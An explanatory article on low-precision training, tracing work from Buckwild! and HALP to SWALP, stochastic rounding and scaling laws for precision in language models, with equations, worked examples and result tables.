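# Christopher Ré and low-precision training, from Buckwild! to scaling laws for precision

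## How fewer bits speed up training, and what Buckwild! showed

Low-precision training does the arithmetic of machine learning with shorter numbers than usual, for instance 8 bits long instead of 32. Shorter numbers take less memory and processing time, but they are less precise, so calculations pick up rounding error. The savings are worthwhile only if the learning algorithm can tolerate that error. Christopher Ré, a computer scientist at Stanford University, co-wrote several papers between 2015 and 2024 on how much error is tolerable, the early ones on simple statistical models and the latest on language models.

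The earliest paper, *Taming the Wild* (De Sa, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), introduced an algorithm called Buckwild! and was written by Christopher De Sa, Ce Zhang, Kunle Olukotun and Ré. *Understanding and Optimizing Asynchronous Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Descent* (De Sa, Feldman and colleagues, 2017), which Olukotun and Ré also co-wrote, measured how fast Buckwild! runs on real processors. *High-Accuracy Low-Precision Training* (De Sa, Leszczynski and colleagues, 2018), by seven people at Cornell and Stanford including Ré, introduced HALP. *SWALP* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method it is named after. Ré was not among its six authors, who were all at Cornell, but De Sa, who had moved there, worked on both HALP and SWALP, which are methods for getting past the limit that rounding sets on accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024)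 is about language models. Tanishq Kumar of Harvard and Zachary Ankner of MIT and the company Databricks led the paper, and Ré is one of its nine authors.

### One training step, and how to round it

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction, until a measure of error (the loss) becomes small. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, does this through a great many small corrections, each of which uses only one example or a few. If w is the list of weights and fᵢ is the loss on example i, one step is

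w ← w − α∇fᵢ(w)

Here the gradient ∇fᵢ(w) points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, and α is the step size, a small positive number.

Most of the Buckwild! experiments train logistic regression, which is about the simplest useful case. An example consists of a list of features x and a yes-or-no label y, written +1 or −1. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products, giving x·w, and the sign of that sum is the prediction. The SGD step works out to

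w ← w + αyx / (1 + exp(y x·w))

Nearly all the work is in two passes over x, one to compute the dot product x·w and one to add a multiple of x to w. The rest is a few operations on single numbers.

By default a computer stores w and x as 32-bit floating-point numbers. These work like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and some leading digits, so neighbouring numbers are close together near zero and far apart among large values. Fixed-point numbers are whole numbers multiplied by one constant scale factor δ. With b bits, the format can hold only the values −δ·2ᵇ⁻¹, …, −δ, 0, δ, …, δ·(2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1). The spacing δ is called the quantization gap, and rounding a number onto this grid is called quantization. (Block floating point, which Yang and colleagues use for neural networks, is a compromise in which a block of numbers shares one exponent that can change during training.) Fixed-point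 arithmetic takes little compute because it is integer arithmetic. Two numbers with the same δ add as integers, and a product of two 8-bit numbers fits in 16 bits.

Training can lose small updates if weights are rounded to the nearest value on the grid, which is the obvious way to quantize. Suppose the weights are stored in 8 bits with δ = 1/64, or about 0.0156, which covers the range from −2 to just under 2. If a weight is 0.5 and an SGD step adds 0.003, nearest rounding turns 0.503 back into 0.5. After 100 such steps the weight should be 0.8, but it is still 0.5.

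Stochastic rounding (also known as unbiased rounding) rounds a number up or down at random. The probability of rounding up is the number's distance from the lower value divided by the gap between the two values. In the example, 0.503 rounds up to 0.5156 with probability 0.003/0.0156 = 0.192 and down to 0.5 with probability 0.808, so the average result is exactly 0.503. In general, E[Q(x)] = x, where Q is the rounding function and x lies within the range of the format. After a hundred such steps, the weight has moved up about 19 times and is near 0.8, give or take 0.06.

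Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues showed the same effect in neural networks in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015). They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using 16-bit fixed-point numbers. With 14 of the 16 bits used for the fractional part, a fully connected network learned equally well with nearest and stochastic rounding. With fewer fractional bits, nearest rounding began to fail because it rounded most updates to zero, but stochastic rounding still worked with 8. A convolutional network, the type common in image recognition, did not converge with nearest rounding. With stochastic rounding and 14 fractional bits, it reached a test error of 0.83%, against 0.77% for 32-bit floating point.

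The averaging property has to hold quite precisely. In *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits*, Fitzgibbon and Felix (2025) trained a small language model with 8-bit floating-point weights, and nearest rounding stalled just as it does in the toy example. A simplified version of stochastic rounding, which used three random bits per number and rounded down slightly too often, did worse than nearest rounding. Its loss fell at first and then shot up. Two versions that corrected most or all of this bias converged. On a larger model of about 350 million parameters, both still converged, but to a higher loss than the 16-bit baseline.

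### Where the speed comes from

Shorter numbers save time in two ways. First, the processor has less data to move. An 8-bit dataset puts a quarter as much load on the memory system as a 32-bit one, and more of it fits in the cache, the small, fast memory on the processor chip. Second, each instruction can do more arithmetic. Modern processors have SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") instructions that apply one operation to a whole register of numbers at once, and a 256-bit register holds eight 32-bit numbers or thirty-two 8-bit ones.

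Which of the two matters depends on the bottleneck. A job is memory-bound if the processor spends its time waiting for data, and compute-bound if data arrives faster than the processor can process it. Logistic regression on a large dataset tends to be memory-bound, since each number read from main memory is used in only a couple of multiplications. Training a large language model is compute-bound because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, it spends most of its time multiplying large matrices. A speedup from moving less data in logistic regression therefore doesn't automatically carry over to language models.

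### Buckwild! in 2015

Buckwild! takes its structure and name from Hogwild!, an earlier algorithm that Ré also co-wrote. SGD is awkward to spread over many processor cores because each step starts from the weights the last step produced. The usual remedy was to let several threads (parallel streams of instructions) work on the same weights and make each one lock them while writing, but threads then spent much of their time waiting. *HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011) removed the locks, so threads can read and write the shared weights at any time and may overwrite each other's work. The method relies on sparse data. If each example involves only a few of the features, as a document contains only a few of the words in a dictionary, two threads seldom touch the same weight at the same moment. Niu and colleagues proved that the speedup on such problems is nearly proportional to the number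 of processors, and in their tests Hogwild! ran about ten times as fast as locking schemes.

Buckwild! keeps the missing locks and shortens the numbers:

1. Before training, round the dataset to 8-bit or 16-bit integers.
2. Start several threads that share a single copy of the weights.
3. Each thread picks an example, reads the weights as they stand at that moment, and computes a correction.
4. The thread rounds the correction to the low-precision format, adds it to the shared weights without waiting for the other threads, and returns to step 3.

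There are now two sources of error, stale weights and rounding. De Sa and colleagues treated both as noise in a single analysis. They assumed a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one whose curvature is at least some c > 0 everywhere, so that there is exactly one best set of weights w*. Success means getting within a squared distance ε of w*. Their bound on the probability that the algorithm has not succeeded after T steps is

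P(failure) ≤ [M²(1 + q²) + LMτ(2 + q²)√ε] / (c²εϑT) × log(e‖w₀ − w*‖²/ε)

M² caps the average squared length of a gradient, L measures how quickly gradients change as the weights move, and τ is the expected delay, in steps, before one thread's write reaches the others. The starting weights are w₀, e is Euler's number, and ϑ is a constant between 0 and 1 that enters the choice of step size. Rounding comes in only through q. The assumption is that rounding is unbiased and never off by more than q times αM, which is roughly the length of a typical step. (The paper's own letter for q is κ, which in the HALP paper stands for something else.)

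The number of steps needed for a given chance of success grows with the noise in the gradients, the delay, and the coarseness of the rounding. Without delay (τ = 0), the second term in the brackets vanishes, and rounding multiplies the required steps by 1 + q². At q = 0.1, that means 1% more steps. The q is squared because an unbiased error cancels on average, so only its variance, at most (qαM)², adds to the squared length of the step. With delay, the relative increase is slightly smaller, because q² is then added to 2 instead of 1.

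So rounding barely changes the bound as long as the gap is small relative to the steps. In the toy example above, the gap is about five times the step, which makes q about 5 and the bound about 28 times larger. q depends on the step size as well as the number format. Higher accuracy requires smaller steps, and with a fixed gap, smaller steps mean a larger q. This causes the accuracy floor that HALP and SWALP were designed to remove.

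The theory does not fully cover the experiments. The bound accounts for rounding the corrections, and also the weights, because weights that already lie on the grid stay on it when a rounded correction is added. But the experiments also used rounded input data, which slightly changes the problem SGD is solving, and the bound has no term for that. The low-precision theory also applies only to convex problems. The paper's result for one non-convex problem, a form of matrix completion, assumes full-precision arithmetic.

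For the tests, De Sa and colleagues ran logistic regression on two text datasets, one remote-sensing dataset and one music dataset. The training losses were as follows.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | 32-bit float | 16-bit integer | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 8,000 | 18,000 | 0.5700 | 0.5700 | 0.5709 |
| Forest | 581,000 | 54 | 0.6463 | 0.6463 | 0.6447 |
| RCV1 | 781,000 | 47,000 | 0.1888 | 0.1888 | 0.1879 |
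| Music | 515,000 | 91 | 0.8785 | 0.8785 | 0.8781 |

At 16 bits, the loss is unchanged to four decimal places. At 8 bits, it changes by at most 0.0016, and on three of the four datasets it goes down. The decreases are probably not a benefit of rounding, as the differences are tiny and there are no error bars. These are training losses, not errors on new data, and earlier work had found that Hogwild! did well on these four datasets.

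*Taming the Wild* reports that Buckwild! ran up to 2.3 times as fast as the best Hogwild! result, for a dense version of RCV1 (one that stores the zeros too) on a machine with twelve cores. In the reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer was unimpressed that the 8-bit version with 24 threads ran only six times as fast as a single 32-bit thread. De Sa and colleagues replied that twelve threads, one per physical core, already used all the memory bandwidth, so further threads interfered with each other. That is a fair answer, and it also explains why shorter numbers helped, since they use less bandwidth. Another reviewer asked them to tone down the 2.3 figure because it came from a small set of problems, which also seems fair.

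A third reviewer, struck by the table of losses, suggested trying a single bit. The researchers did, and reported that 1-bit arithmetic threw away too much information to give good results. They also tried 4 bits, which was slower than 8 because Intel's processors had no SIMD instructions for 4-bit numbers, so the program had to do extra work to handle them.

### What the hardware measurements added in 2017

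The 2015 paper left open which numbers in the algorithm should use fewer bits, and how much each choice would help. In 2017, De Sa and colleagues addressed this by sorting the numbers in SGD into four classes, each of which can have its own precision. Dataset numbers are the inputs, which stay constant and stream in from main memory. Model numbers are the weights, which change constantly and usually sit in cache. Gradient numbers are the intermediate values inside a step. Communication numbers are those that threads explicitly send each other; Hogwild! and Buckwild! have none, because their threads communicate through the shared weights.

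They judged every choice on two scales. Hardware efficiency is how fast the machine gets through steps, and statistical efficiency is how much good each step does. A change that doubles one and halves the other gains nothing. For the first they counted how many dataset numbers a single thread processes per second on an Intel Xeon server processor. In billions per second, some of the results were:

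| Dataset precision | Model precision | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 32-bit float | 0.936 | 0.101 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.739 | 0.106 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 3.339 | 0.166 |
| 8-bit | 32-bit float | 0.999 | 0.089 |
| 32-bit float | 8-bit | 0.203 | 0.103 |

On dense data, going from 32 bits to 8 makes the program 3.6 times as fast, close to the fourfold gain that the bit count would suggest. On sparse data, where 3% of the entries were nonzero, the gain is only 1.6 times, and going to 16 bits gains almost nothing. A sparse example is a list of positions and values, so the program has to pick out scattered weights, which SIMD handles poorly. Sparsity was what originally made Hogwild! safe, though the 2015 analysis had by then removed the need for it. In the last two rows, which mix formats, shortening only the data barely helps, and shortening only the weights makes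 the program more than four times slower.

These figures are for a single thread, but they seem to carry over to many threads. De Sa and colleagues fitted a simple formula that multiplies the single-thread speed, which is determined by the number formats, by a factor for how well the work divides among threads, which is determined by the size of the model. The predicted speed was within 50% of the measured speed for 90% of the configurations they tested, which is rough but accurate enough for choosing a format.

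The gain on dense data required hand-written code. The core operation is to multiply many pairs of 8-bit numbers and add up the products, and the Xeon has one instruction that multiplies 8-bit pairs and adds neighbouring products into 16-bit results. C++ has no direct way to express this combined operation, so GCC, the standard compiler, converted every 8-bit number to a 32-bit float, which spread one register over four, and then multiplied and added, using almost a dozen instructions in all. For 8-bit dense problems, the hand-written version was 9.7 times faster than the compiler's on average, and up to 11 times faster. The figure of 11 also appears in the paper's abstract, where it compares hand-written with compiler-generated low-precision code, not 8-bit code with 32-bit code. Dividing 3.339 by 9.7 gives about 0.34, so a programmer who only changed the number type and recompiled would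 probably have ended up with slower code than well-tuned 32-bit code.

Stochastic rounding added computation because it needs a random number for every weight it writes. Producing these numbers with a standard generator took longer than the rest of the step. De Sa and colleagues switched to a much cruder and faster generator and reused its output across many weights. The rounding errors were then no longer independent, but each was still zero on average, and convergence hardly suffered. In some cases, stochastic rounding became as fast as rounding to the nearest value.

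They also tested 4-bit arithmetic. The instructions for it did not exist, so they timed a program that used 8-bit instructions as stand-ins, assuming that real 4-bit ones would take equally long. The program's output was meaningless, but it ran in about half the time of the 8-bit version. They noted that 4 bits often hurt statistical efficiency, so even if each step were faster, training might not take less time. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure, does not have this limitation because it can do arithmetic at any width. On the FPGA, lower precision raised throughput by up to 2.5 times while using less of the chip. The FPGA processed 0.339 billion numbers per second per watt, compared with 0.143 billion for the Xeon.

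The core measurements in the 2017 paper are all of linear models on CPUs. It also reports that a support vector machine (another classifier with a convex loss) ran 5.9 times faster on MNIST at 8 bits than at 32, with results within a percent of full precision. That speedup is larger than the fourfold cut in bits explains, perhaps because the smaller model also fits better in cache. Single convolution layers, of the sizes needed for MNIST and the small-image dataset CIFAR10, ran 2 times faster at 16 bits and 3 times faster at 8 than at 32. A small neural network called LeNet trained accurately with stochastic rounding even when its weights had fewer than 8 bits. But the LeNet test only simulated low precision in software, which was too slow for ImageNet, the large image collection used for timing. The paper did not show a whole neural network training faster with fewer bits.

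## How HALP and SWALP get past the accuracy limit set by rounding

Low-precision SGD makes quick progress at first, then stalls some distance from the best weights, however long it runs. One reason is that the number format may not be able to represent the best weights exactly. Stanford DAWN's 2018 blog post announcing the HALP algorithm gives the example of a format that holds only whole numbers from −128 to 127. If the best weight is 100.5, training can never get closer than 0.5.

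Noise usually does more damage. Even with exact arithmetic, SGD keeps jittering around the optimum because each example pulls the weights in a slightly different direction. The standard remedy is a smaller step size α, and rounding makes that remedy much weaker. Take the loss f(w) = ½w², whose optimum is 0, and suppose each gradient has a random error of typical size σ. Every step pulls the weight a fraction α of the way towards 0 and adds gradient noise with variance α²σ². Stochastic rounding adds noise of its own. For an update of length s, shorter than the gap δ, its variance is s(δ − s), or roughly sδ when s is small. Since s is proportional to α, halving the step size halves the rounding noise, but it also halves the pull towards the optimum. If δ is small compared with σ, the average squared distance from the optimum settles at about

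ασ²/2 + 0.4σδ

and a smaller step shrinks only the first term. Yang and colleagues proved in the SWALP paper that tuning cannot get round this. For this loss, with normally distributed gradient noise, the long-run squared distance is at least a constant times σδ at every step size. With δ = 1/64 and σ = 1, the estimate above comes to 0.006, about a hundred times the worst error that the grid alone would force (half a gap, squared).

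### HALP: less noise and a moving grid

HALP deals with the gradient noise through a known method, stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG), which Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang published in 2013. SVRG divides training into epochs. At the start of each one it takes a snapshot w̃ of the weights and computes the exact gradient there, g̃ = ∇f(w̃), averaged over all N examples. Then it takes many cheap steps, each using a single example:

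w ← w − α(∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(w̃) + g̃)

The average of ∇fᵢ(w̃) over all the examples is g̃, so the two extra terms cancel on average and the expected step still follows the true gradient. When w is near w̃, the peculiarities of example i affect ∇fᵢ(w) and ∇fᵢ(w̃) almost equally, so the subtraction removes most of their effect. The noise therefore shrinks toward zero as training converges, even with a constant step size. On strongly convex losses, SVRG's error falls by a constant factor each epoch, so reducing it tenfold takes a fixed number of extra epochs, whereas plain SGD needs about ten times as many steps.

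De Sa and colleagues first tried SVRG with only the weights rounded. They proved that the error (the loss minus the lowest possible loss) falls by a factor γ each epoch until it reaches a floor of at most 2dδ²L/(γ(1 − γ)), where d is the number of weights and L is the largest curvature of any single example's loss. This floor is proportional to δ² instead of δ, so variance reduction already helps a good deal, but it can't remove the floor because the grid of representable weights stays fixed.

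Bit centering moves the grid. HALP keeps the snapshot w̃ in full precision and stores only the offset from it, z = w − w̃, in b bits. As training converges the offsets get smaller, so the same number of bits can cover a narrower range more finely. If the curvature is at least μ everywhere (the constant called c in the Buckwild! analysis), the optimum lies within a distance ‖g̃‖/μ of the snapshot. At each epoch HALP therefore resets the gap to

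δ = ‖g̃‖ / (μ(2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1))

which makes the grid just wide enough to reach the optimum.

As an example, suppose HALP minimizes f(w) = ½(w − 0.73)², for which μ = 1, using 4 bits. The offset can then be any whole number of gaps from −8 to 7. At the starting point w̃ = 0, the gradient is −0.73, so the gap is 0.73/7 = 0.104. If the first epoch ends one grid point short of the optimum, at 0.626, the gradient there is −0.104 and the next gap is 0.104/7, or 0.015. If the second epoch also ends one point short, at 0.715, the third gap is 0.002. HALP could do better in this simple case, because a grid point falls exactly on 0.73, but with many weights the optimum will usually lie between grid points. Each epoch in this example cuts the error by a factor of seven with an offset of only 4 bits. A fixed 4-bit grid over the same range would keep its gap of 0.104.

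### What the guarantee costs

The main theorem in the HALP paper is that the error falls by a factor γ every epoch, with no floor, if two conditions hold. They depend on the condition number κ = L/μ. The number of bits must satisfy

b > 1 + log₂(1 + κ√(2d(1 + γ))/γ)

and the number of steps in an epoch must be at least

T = 8κ(1 + γ) / (γ² − 2κ²d(1 + γ)/(2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)²)

With a condition number of 10, 100 weights and γ = 0.5, the theorem requires at least 10 bits for HALP. At 10 bits, each epoch takes about 888 steps. At 16 bits it takes about 480, practically the same as full-precision SVRG. Going from 16 bits to 10 therefore makes each epoch 1.85 times as long, but each step is only 1.6 times as fast if the time per step is proportional to the number of bits. Under that assumption, HALP is slower overall at 10 bits than at 16. At 11 bits an epoch takes about 542 steps, which would make HALP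 faster than at 16 bits.

The theorem's sufficient conditions look pessimistic. In linear regression without regularization, κ as defined here is never smaller than the number of weights, so the theorem would require at least 12 bits for a problem with 100 features. Yet when De Sa and colleagues ran 8-bit HALP on a synthetic regression problem of that size, it kept converging until error from the 64-bit arithmetic outside the inner loop stopped it. But when they raised the condition number in a series of synthetic problems, both 8-bit and 16-bit HALP worked up to some threshold and then suddenly did worse than SVRG.

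### HALP's speed and accuracy in tests

HALP can save time only if its inner loop avoids full-precision arithmetic. For a linear model, each step needs the dot product of an example x with w̃ + z. HALP computes x·w̃ once per epoch, during the pass that produces g̃, and stores the result. The inner loop then has to compute only x·z, a dot product of two low-precision vectors. The pass over the whole dataset stays in full precision, so it could account for most of the computation when the dataset is large and the problem is well-conditioned.

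De Sa and colleagues timed ten-class logistic regression on MNIST and on a synthetic dataset with 10,000 features, using a 56-core server. The table gives the time per pass over the data, relative to 8-bit SGD.

| Algorithm | Precision | MNIST | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 64-bit | 2.10 | 4.08 |
| SVRG | 64-bit | 2.70 | 5.30 |
| SGD | 8-bit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVRG without bit centering | 8-bit | 1.14 | 1.22 |
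| HALP | 8-bit | 1.13 | 1.24 |

HALP is 4.3 times as fast as SVRG on the synthetic data, which is the source of the paper's "up to 4×". On MNIST it is 2.4 times as fast, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as up to 3. Both comparisons are with 64-bit SVRG. A 32-bit baseline would move half as much data, so HALP's lead over it would probably be much smaller. Plain 8-bit SGD takes less time per pass than HALP on both datasets, so HALP's advantage over it is reaching an accuracy that 8-bit SGD can't. All the SVRG variants ran their full-gradient pass on 56 threads.

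The accuracy results support the theory. Measured by the size of the remaining gradient, 8-bit HALP beat every other method on MNIST except 64-bit SVRG, and on the synthetic data it surprisingly beat that too. It did so because an 8-bit offset has a limited range, which stops the weights from moving too far in one epoch, and not because of rounding. With the same limited range, 16-bit HALP did equally well. It lost the advantage when De Sa and colleagues gave it a wider range but kept the same gap between representable numbers as in the 8-bit version.

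Time per pass doesn't determine how long it takes to reach a given accuracy. Marzoev and De Sa measured that time in a two-page preliminary paper, *High Accuracy SGD Using Low-Precision Arithmetic and Variance Reduction (for Linear Models)*. On synthetic logistic regression problems with 100,000 examples, 8-bit HALP came close to the optimum sooner than the implementation in scikit-learn, a popular Python library. This is encouraging, but scikit-learn's implementation differs from theirs in more than precision.

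The 2018 paper tested HALP on two neural networks. One was a ResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, and the other was an LSTM, an older kind of language model, trained on a small collection of Shakespeare's text. With 8 bits, HALP came close to full-precision SVRG in training loss on both. It also matched SVRG's accuracy on new images but did worse on new text. These results don't show whether HALP trains neural networks faster, because the software computed in full precision and only simulated rounding when it updated the weights.

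De Sa and colleagues extended bit centering to floating-point numbers in a longer draft, formatted for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and marked as submitted in January 2019. Floating-point rounding error is proportional to the size of the number, so a small offset automatically has a small error. They also worked out how to apply bit centering to addition, multiplication, division and other functions, so that HALP can handle any loss built from them. In one regression test, with 1024-bit arithmetic for the centre and only 8-bit floating point in the inner loop, HALP reduced the gradient to around 10⁻¹²⁰. For a general loss, however, the algorithm has to store intermediate results for every training example at the start of each epoch, which would take an enormous amount of memory with a large network and dataset.

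The draft reports no running times, and its neural-network tests, now at 16 bits, are still simulations. In the largest test, a ResNet18 reached 87.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 16-bit SGD and 88.8% with 32-bit SGD. A further 100 epochs of 16-bit HALP raised the 16-bit model to 88.6%. Most of that gain came from the extra training, since 100 more epochs of retuned 16-bit SGD got to within about 0.3 points of HALP.

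### SWALP: averaging out the rounding errors

SWALP keeps the grid fixed. It runs ordinary low-precision SGD for a warm-up period, then continues at a fairly high step size, adding the current weights to a running average every c steps. This average is the final model. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues introduced this kind of weight averaging in 2018 to make full-precision networks do better on new data. In low-precision training it also reduces rounding error, because stochastic rounding sends some weights up and others down and the errors cancel. If the grid points are 0.1 apart and the best weight is 0.73, the weight might spend 70% of its time at 0.7 and 30% at 0.8, which averages to 0.73.

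For a quadratic loss, the average converges to the exact optimum. Once the weights have stopped drifting, the average update must be zero. Rounding errors and gradient noise are zero on average, so the average gradient must be zero as well. The gradient of a quadratic is a linear function of the weights, which means that the average gradient equals the gradient at the average weights, and only the optimum has a gradient of zero. Yang and colleagues' bound on the expected squared distance after T steps is

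‖w₀ − w*‖² / (α²μ²T²) + c(α²σ² + δ²d/4) / (α²μ²T)

Both terms of the bound vanish as T grows, whatever the rounding gap δ, so coarse rounding slows training but doesn't limit its final accuracy. If the rounding term δ²d/4 is three times the gradient-noise term α²σ², the second term of the bound needs four times as many steps to reach a given level as it would without rounding. SWALP also converges more slowly than HALP, since its squared distance falls roughly as 1/T instead of by a constant factor per epoch.

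If the curvature varies, the average gradient differs from the gradient at the average of the weights. The difference is proportional to the squared spread of the weights around the optimum, which for low-precision SGD is proportional to δ. The average of the weights therefore misses the optimum by a distance proportional to δ. SWALP's floor is a squared distance, so it is proportional to δ², while SGD's is proportional to δ at best. One more fractional bit halves δ, which halves SGD's floor but quarters SWALP's, so SWALP should need about half as many fractional bits. In a test with logistic regression on MNIST, SWALP matched full-precision SGD with 4 fractional bits, while low-precision SGD needed 10.

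For neural networks, Yang and colleagues rounded the weights, activations, gradients and momentum to 8 bits in block floating point. The table shows error rates in percent on test images. Full precision means 32-bit arithmetic, and the third column is for full-precision SGD with weight averaging.

| Network and dataset | 32-bit SGD | 32-bit averaging | 8-bit SGD | 8-bit SWALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
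| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.81 | 6.51 | 7.61 | 6.70 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 4.63 | 4.03 | 5.83 | 5.01 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 27.23 | 25.93 | 29.59 | 26.65 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 22.20 | 19.95 | 23.97 | 21.76 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30.49 | 29.74 | 36.56 | 34.18 |

SWALP is more accurate than 8-bit SGD in every row. Yang and colleagues also claim in the abstract that it can match full-precision SGD. It did so in three of the four CIFAR results, but not on ImageNet, where the best run used 30 more epochs than the SGD runs and recovered only about 40% of the accuracy lost to rounding. They acknowledged this gap and called the experiments preliminary. Averaging also improves full-precision training, so the third column is the fairer baseline, and SWALP is less accurate than that baseline in every row.

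The paper gives no timings either, because its experiments simulated the 8-bit format, with hardware left for future work. It reports that VGG16 takes 53.3 MB of memory in 32-bit numbers and 14.6 MB in the 8-bit format.

SWALP would be much easier to build into an existing training program. Its only high-precision number is the running average, which the 8-bit computation never uses. A separate processor could update the average once per epoch, and 9 bits were enough to store it. HALP needs a full-precision centre, which every step uses, and a regular full-precision pass over all the data. It also needs a value for μ, which De Sa and colleagues chose by trial and error, settling on 2.5 for MNIST and 256 for the synthetic data. But HALP's guarantee covers every strongly convex loss, given enough bits, while SWALP reaches the exact optimum only for quadratics. SWALP's theory also assumes that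 only the weights are rounded. Neither guarantee applies to neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

### From moving grids to a 32-bit master copy

De Sa later worked on a simpler fix. In *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020), Zamirai, Zhang, De Sa and a fourth author asked whether a chip with only 16-bit arithmetic units could match the accuracy of 32-bit training. De Sa's co-authors worked on it at SambaNova Systems, an accelerator company. The HALP draft had disclosed that De Sa and Ré had a financial interest in SambaNova. The paper studies bfloat16, a format with the range of a 32-bit float but only two or three decimal digits of precision.

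Rounding weights to the nearest value provably creates its own limit on accuracy because it loses small updates, and smaller steps make this limit worse. On BERT, a language model, it lowered validation accuracy by 7 percentage points. Keeping just the weights in 32 bits removed the loss, so the problem was in the weight update rather than the rest of the arithmetic. Stochastic rounding of the update matched 32-bit accuracy on five of seven tasks. Kahan summation, which stores each weight's rounding error in a second 16-bit number and adds it back later, matched it on all seven but doubled the memory needed for weights.

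The usual practice today is mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer but adds the updates to a 32-bit master copy of the weights. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) explains that the master copy is used to accumulate small updates. Its extra precision avoids the accuracy floor without bit centering or SWALP's averaging, but it takes up memory. Stochastic rounding may make the master copy unnecessary. In *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025) trained language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters in bfloat16 with stochastic rounding. Compared with mixed precision, this gave better results and up to 1.54 times the throughput, and used 30% less memory.

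A master copy doesn't prevent every problem with small updates, because the program still rounds the copy before using it. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning on language models, where nearest rounding often left the bfloat16 weights unchanged for several steps. When they rounded the 32-bit master copy stochastically instead, training converged as fast as with FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing.

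In 4-bit training, whether stochastic rounding helps depends on which values are rounded. In *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025), a model with 1.3 billion parameters matched 16-bit training only when its 4-bit backward pass, which computes gradients, used stochastic rounding. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that stochastic rounding of gradients kept a 1.2-billion-parameter model stable, but that training diverged when weights or activations were rounded the same way. A likely reason is that stochastic rounding, though correct on average, makes larger individual errors than nearest rounding.

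## The scaling law for precision, and why long training can make rounding more harmful

HALP and SWALP show how close training can get to the best weights if it rounds along the way, but developers of large language models usually want to know what loss a run of a given size will end with. Kumar and colleagues set out to predict how that loss depends on the number of bits.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that a simple formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, predicts it well:

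L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are positive constants, which researchers fit to the results of many smaller runs. The first term is the loss added by the model's limited size, the second is the loss added by limited training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Under this law, the best use of a training budget is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers use far more, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

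### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Kumar and colleagues propose that training with rounded numbers is like training a smaller model. They keep the Chinchilla law but replace N with an effective parameter count:

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) · (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) · (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w, P_a and P_kv are the numbers of bits used for the weights, the activations and the attention cache. Activations are the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, and the attention cache stores what the model needs to use earlier tokens. Each factor is the share of the parameters that survives rounding that part. The matching γ is the number of extra bits needed to shrink the lost share by a factor of e, about 2.7.

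The factors multiply because the three kinds of rounding seem to reduce the model's effective parameter count independently. If rounding the weights cuts that count to 70% of the original, and rounding the cache cuts it to 83%, doing both cuts it to 83% of 70%, or 58%. To test this, the researchers fitted the γs once on runs that rounded a single part and once on runs that rounded several parts together. The two sets of constants predicted the losses about equally well.

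The actual fits include an offset in each exponent, which the paper omits from its printed formulas to keep them readable. With the offsets put back, the published constants give these shares:

| Bits | Weights | Activations | Attention cache | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

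A model trained entirely in 4 bits would need about five times as many parameters to make up for the rounding. For a model with 220 million parameters and 26 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 3.20 without rounding, 3.23 at 8 bits and 3.59 at 4. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend on the architecture and dataset, and that the trends matter more than the numbers.

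Activations are the most sensitive to rounding, partly because all the activations in a layer shared one scale factor while each channel of the weights had its own. But activations were still more sensitive than weights when both used the same scheme. The cache has the smallest γ, so the harm from rounding it sets in abruptly as precision falls. Rounding it to 6 bits has almost no effect, but at 3 bits training often diverged.

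### What the fits rest on

The law is based on 465 training runs, with models of 30 to 220 million parameters, 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and precisions from 3 to 12 bits alongside 16-bit baselines. The researchers kept the models small so they could reach high ratios of tokens to parameters, up to nearly 1,000. The main runs used integer formats, but the researchers also trained larger models, up to 1.7 billion parameters, in floating point. The larger models' losses followed the predicted trend but were slightly lower, since floating point suits the values in a neural network better, and the difference was more obvious at 4 bits.

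Several other formulas fitted nearly as well as the effective parameter count. For runs that rounded only the weights, Kumar and colleagues compared six formulas on held-out data, using R², the share of the variation that a formula explains. The effective parameter count scored 0.82 with three fitted constants. A version that also shrank the amount of data scored 0.84 with four, but they rejected it for simplicity. The weakest, a separate penalty that depended only on the number of bits, scored 0.71. Given these scores, the effective parameter count is a convenient summary, and calling it a law of nature would be a stretch. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression (2026)*, which begins to develop a theory for a simple linear model, describes what is known about low-precision scaling as still mostly empirical.

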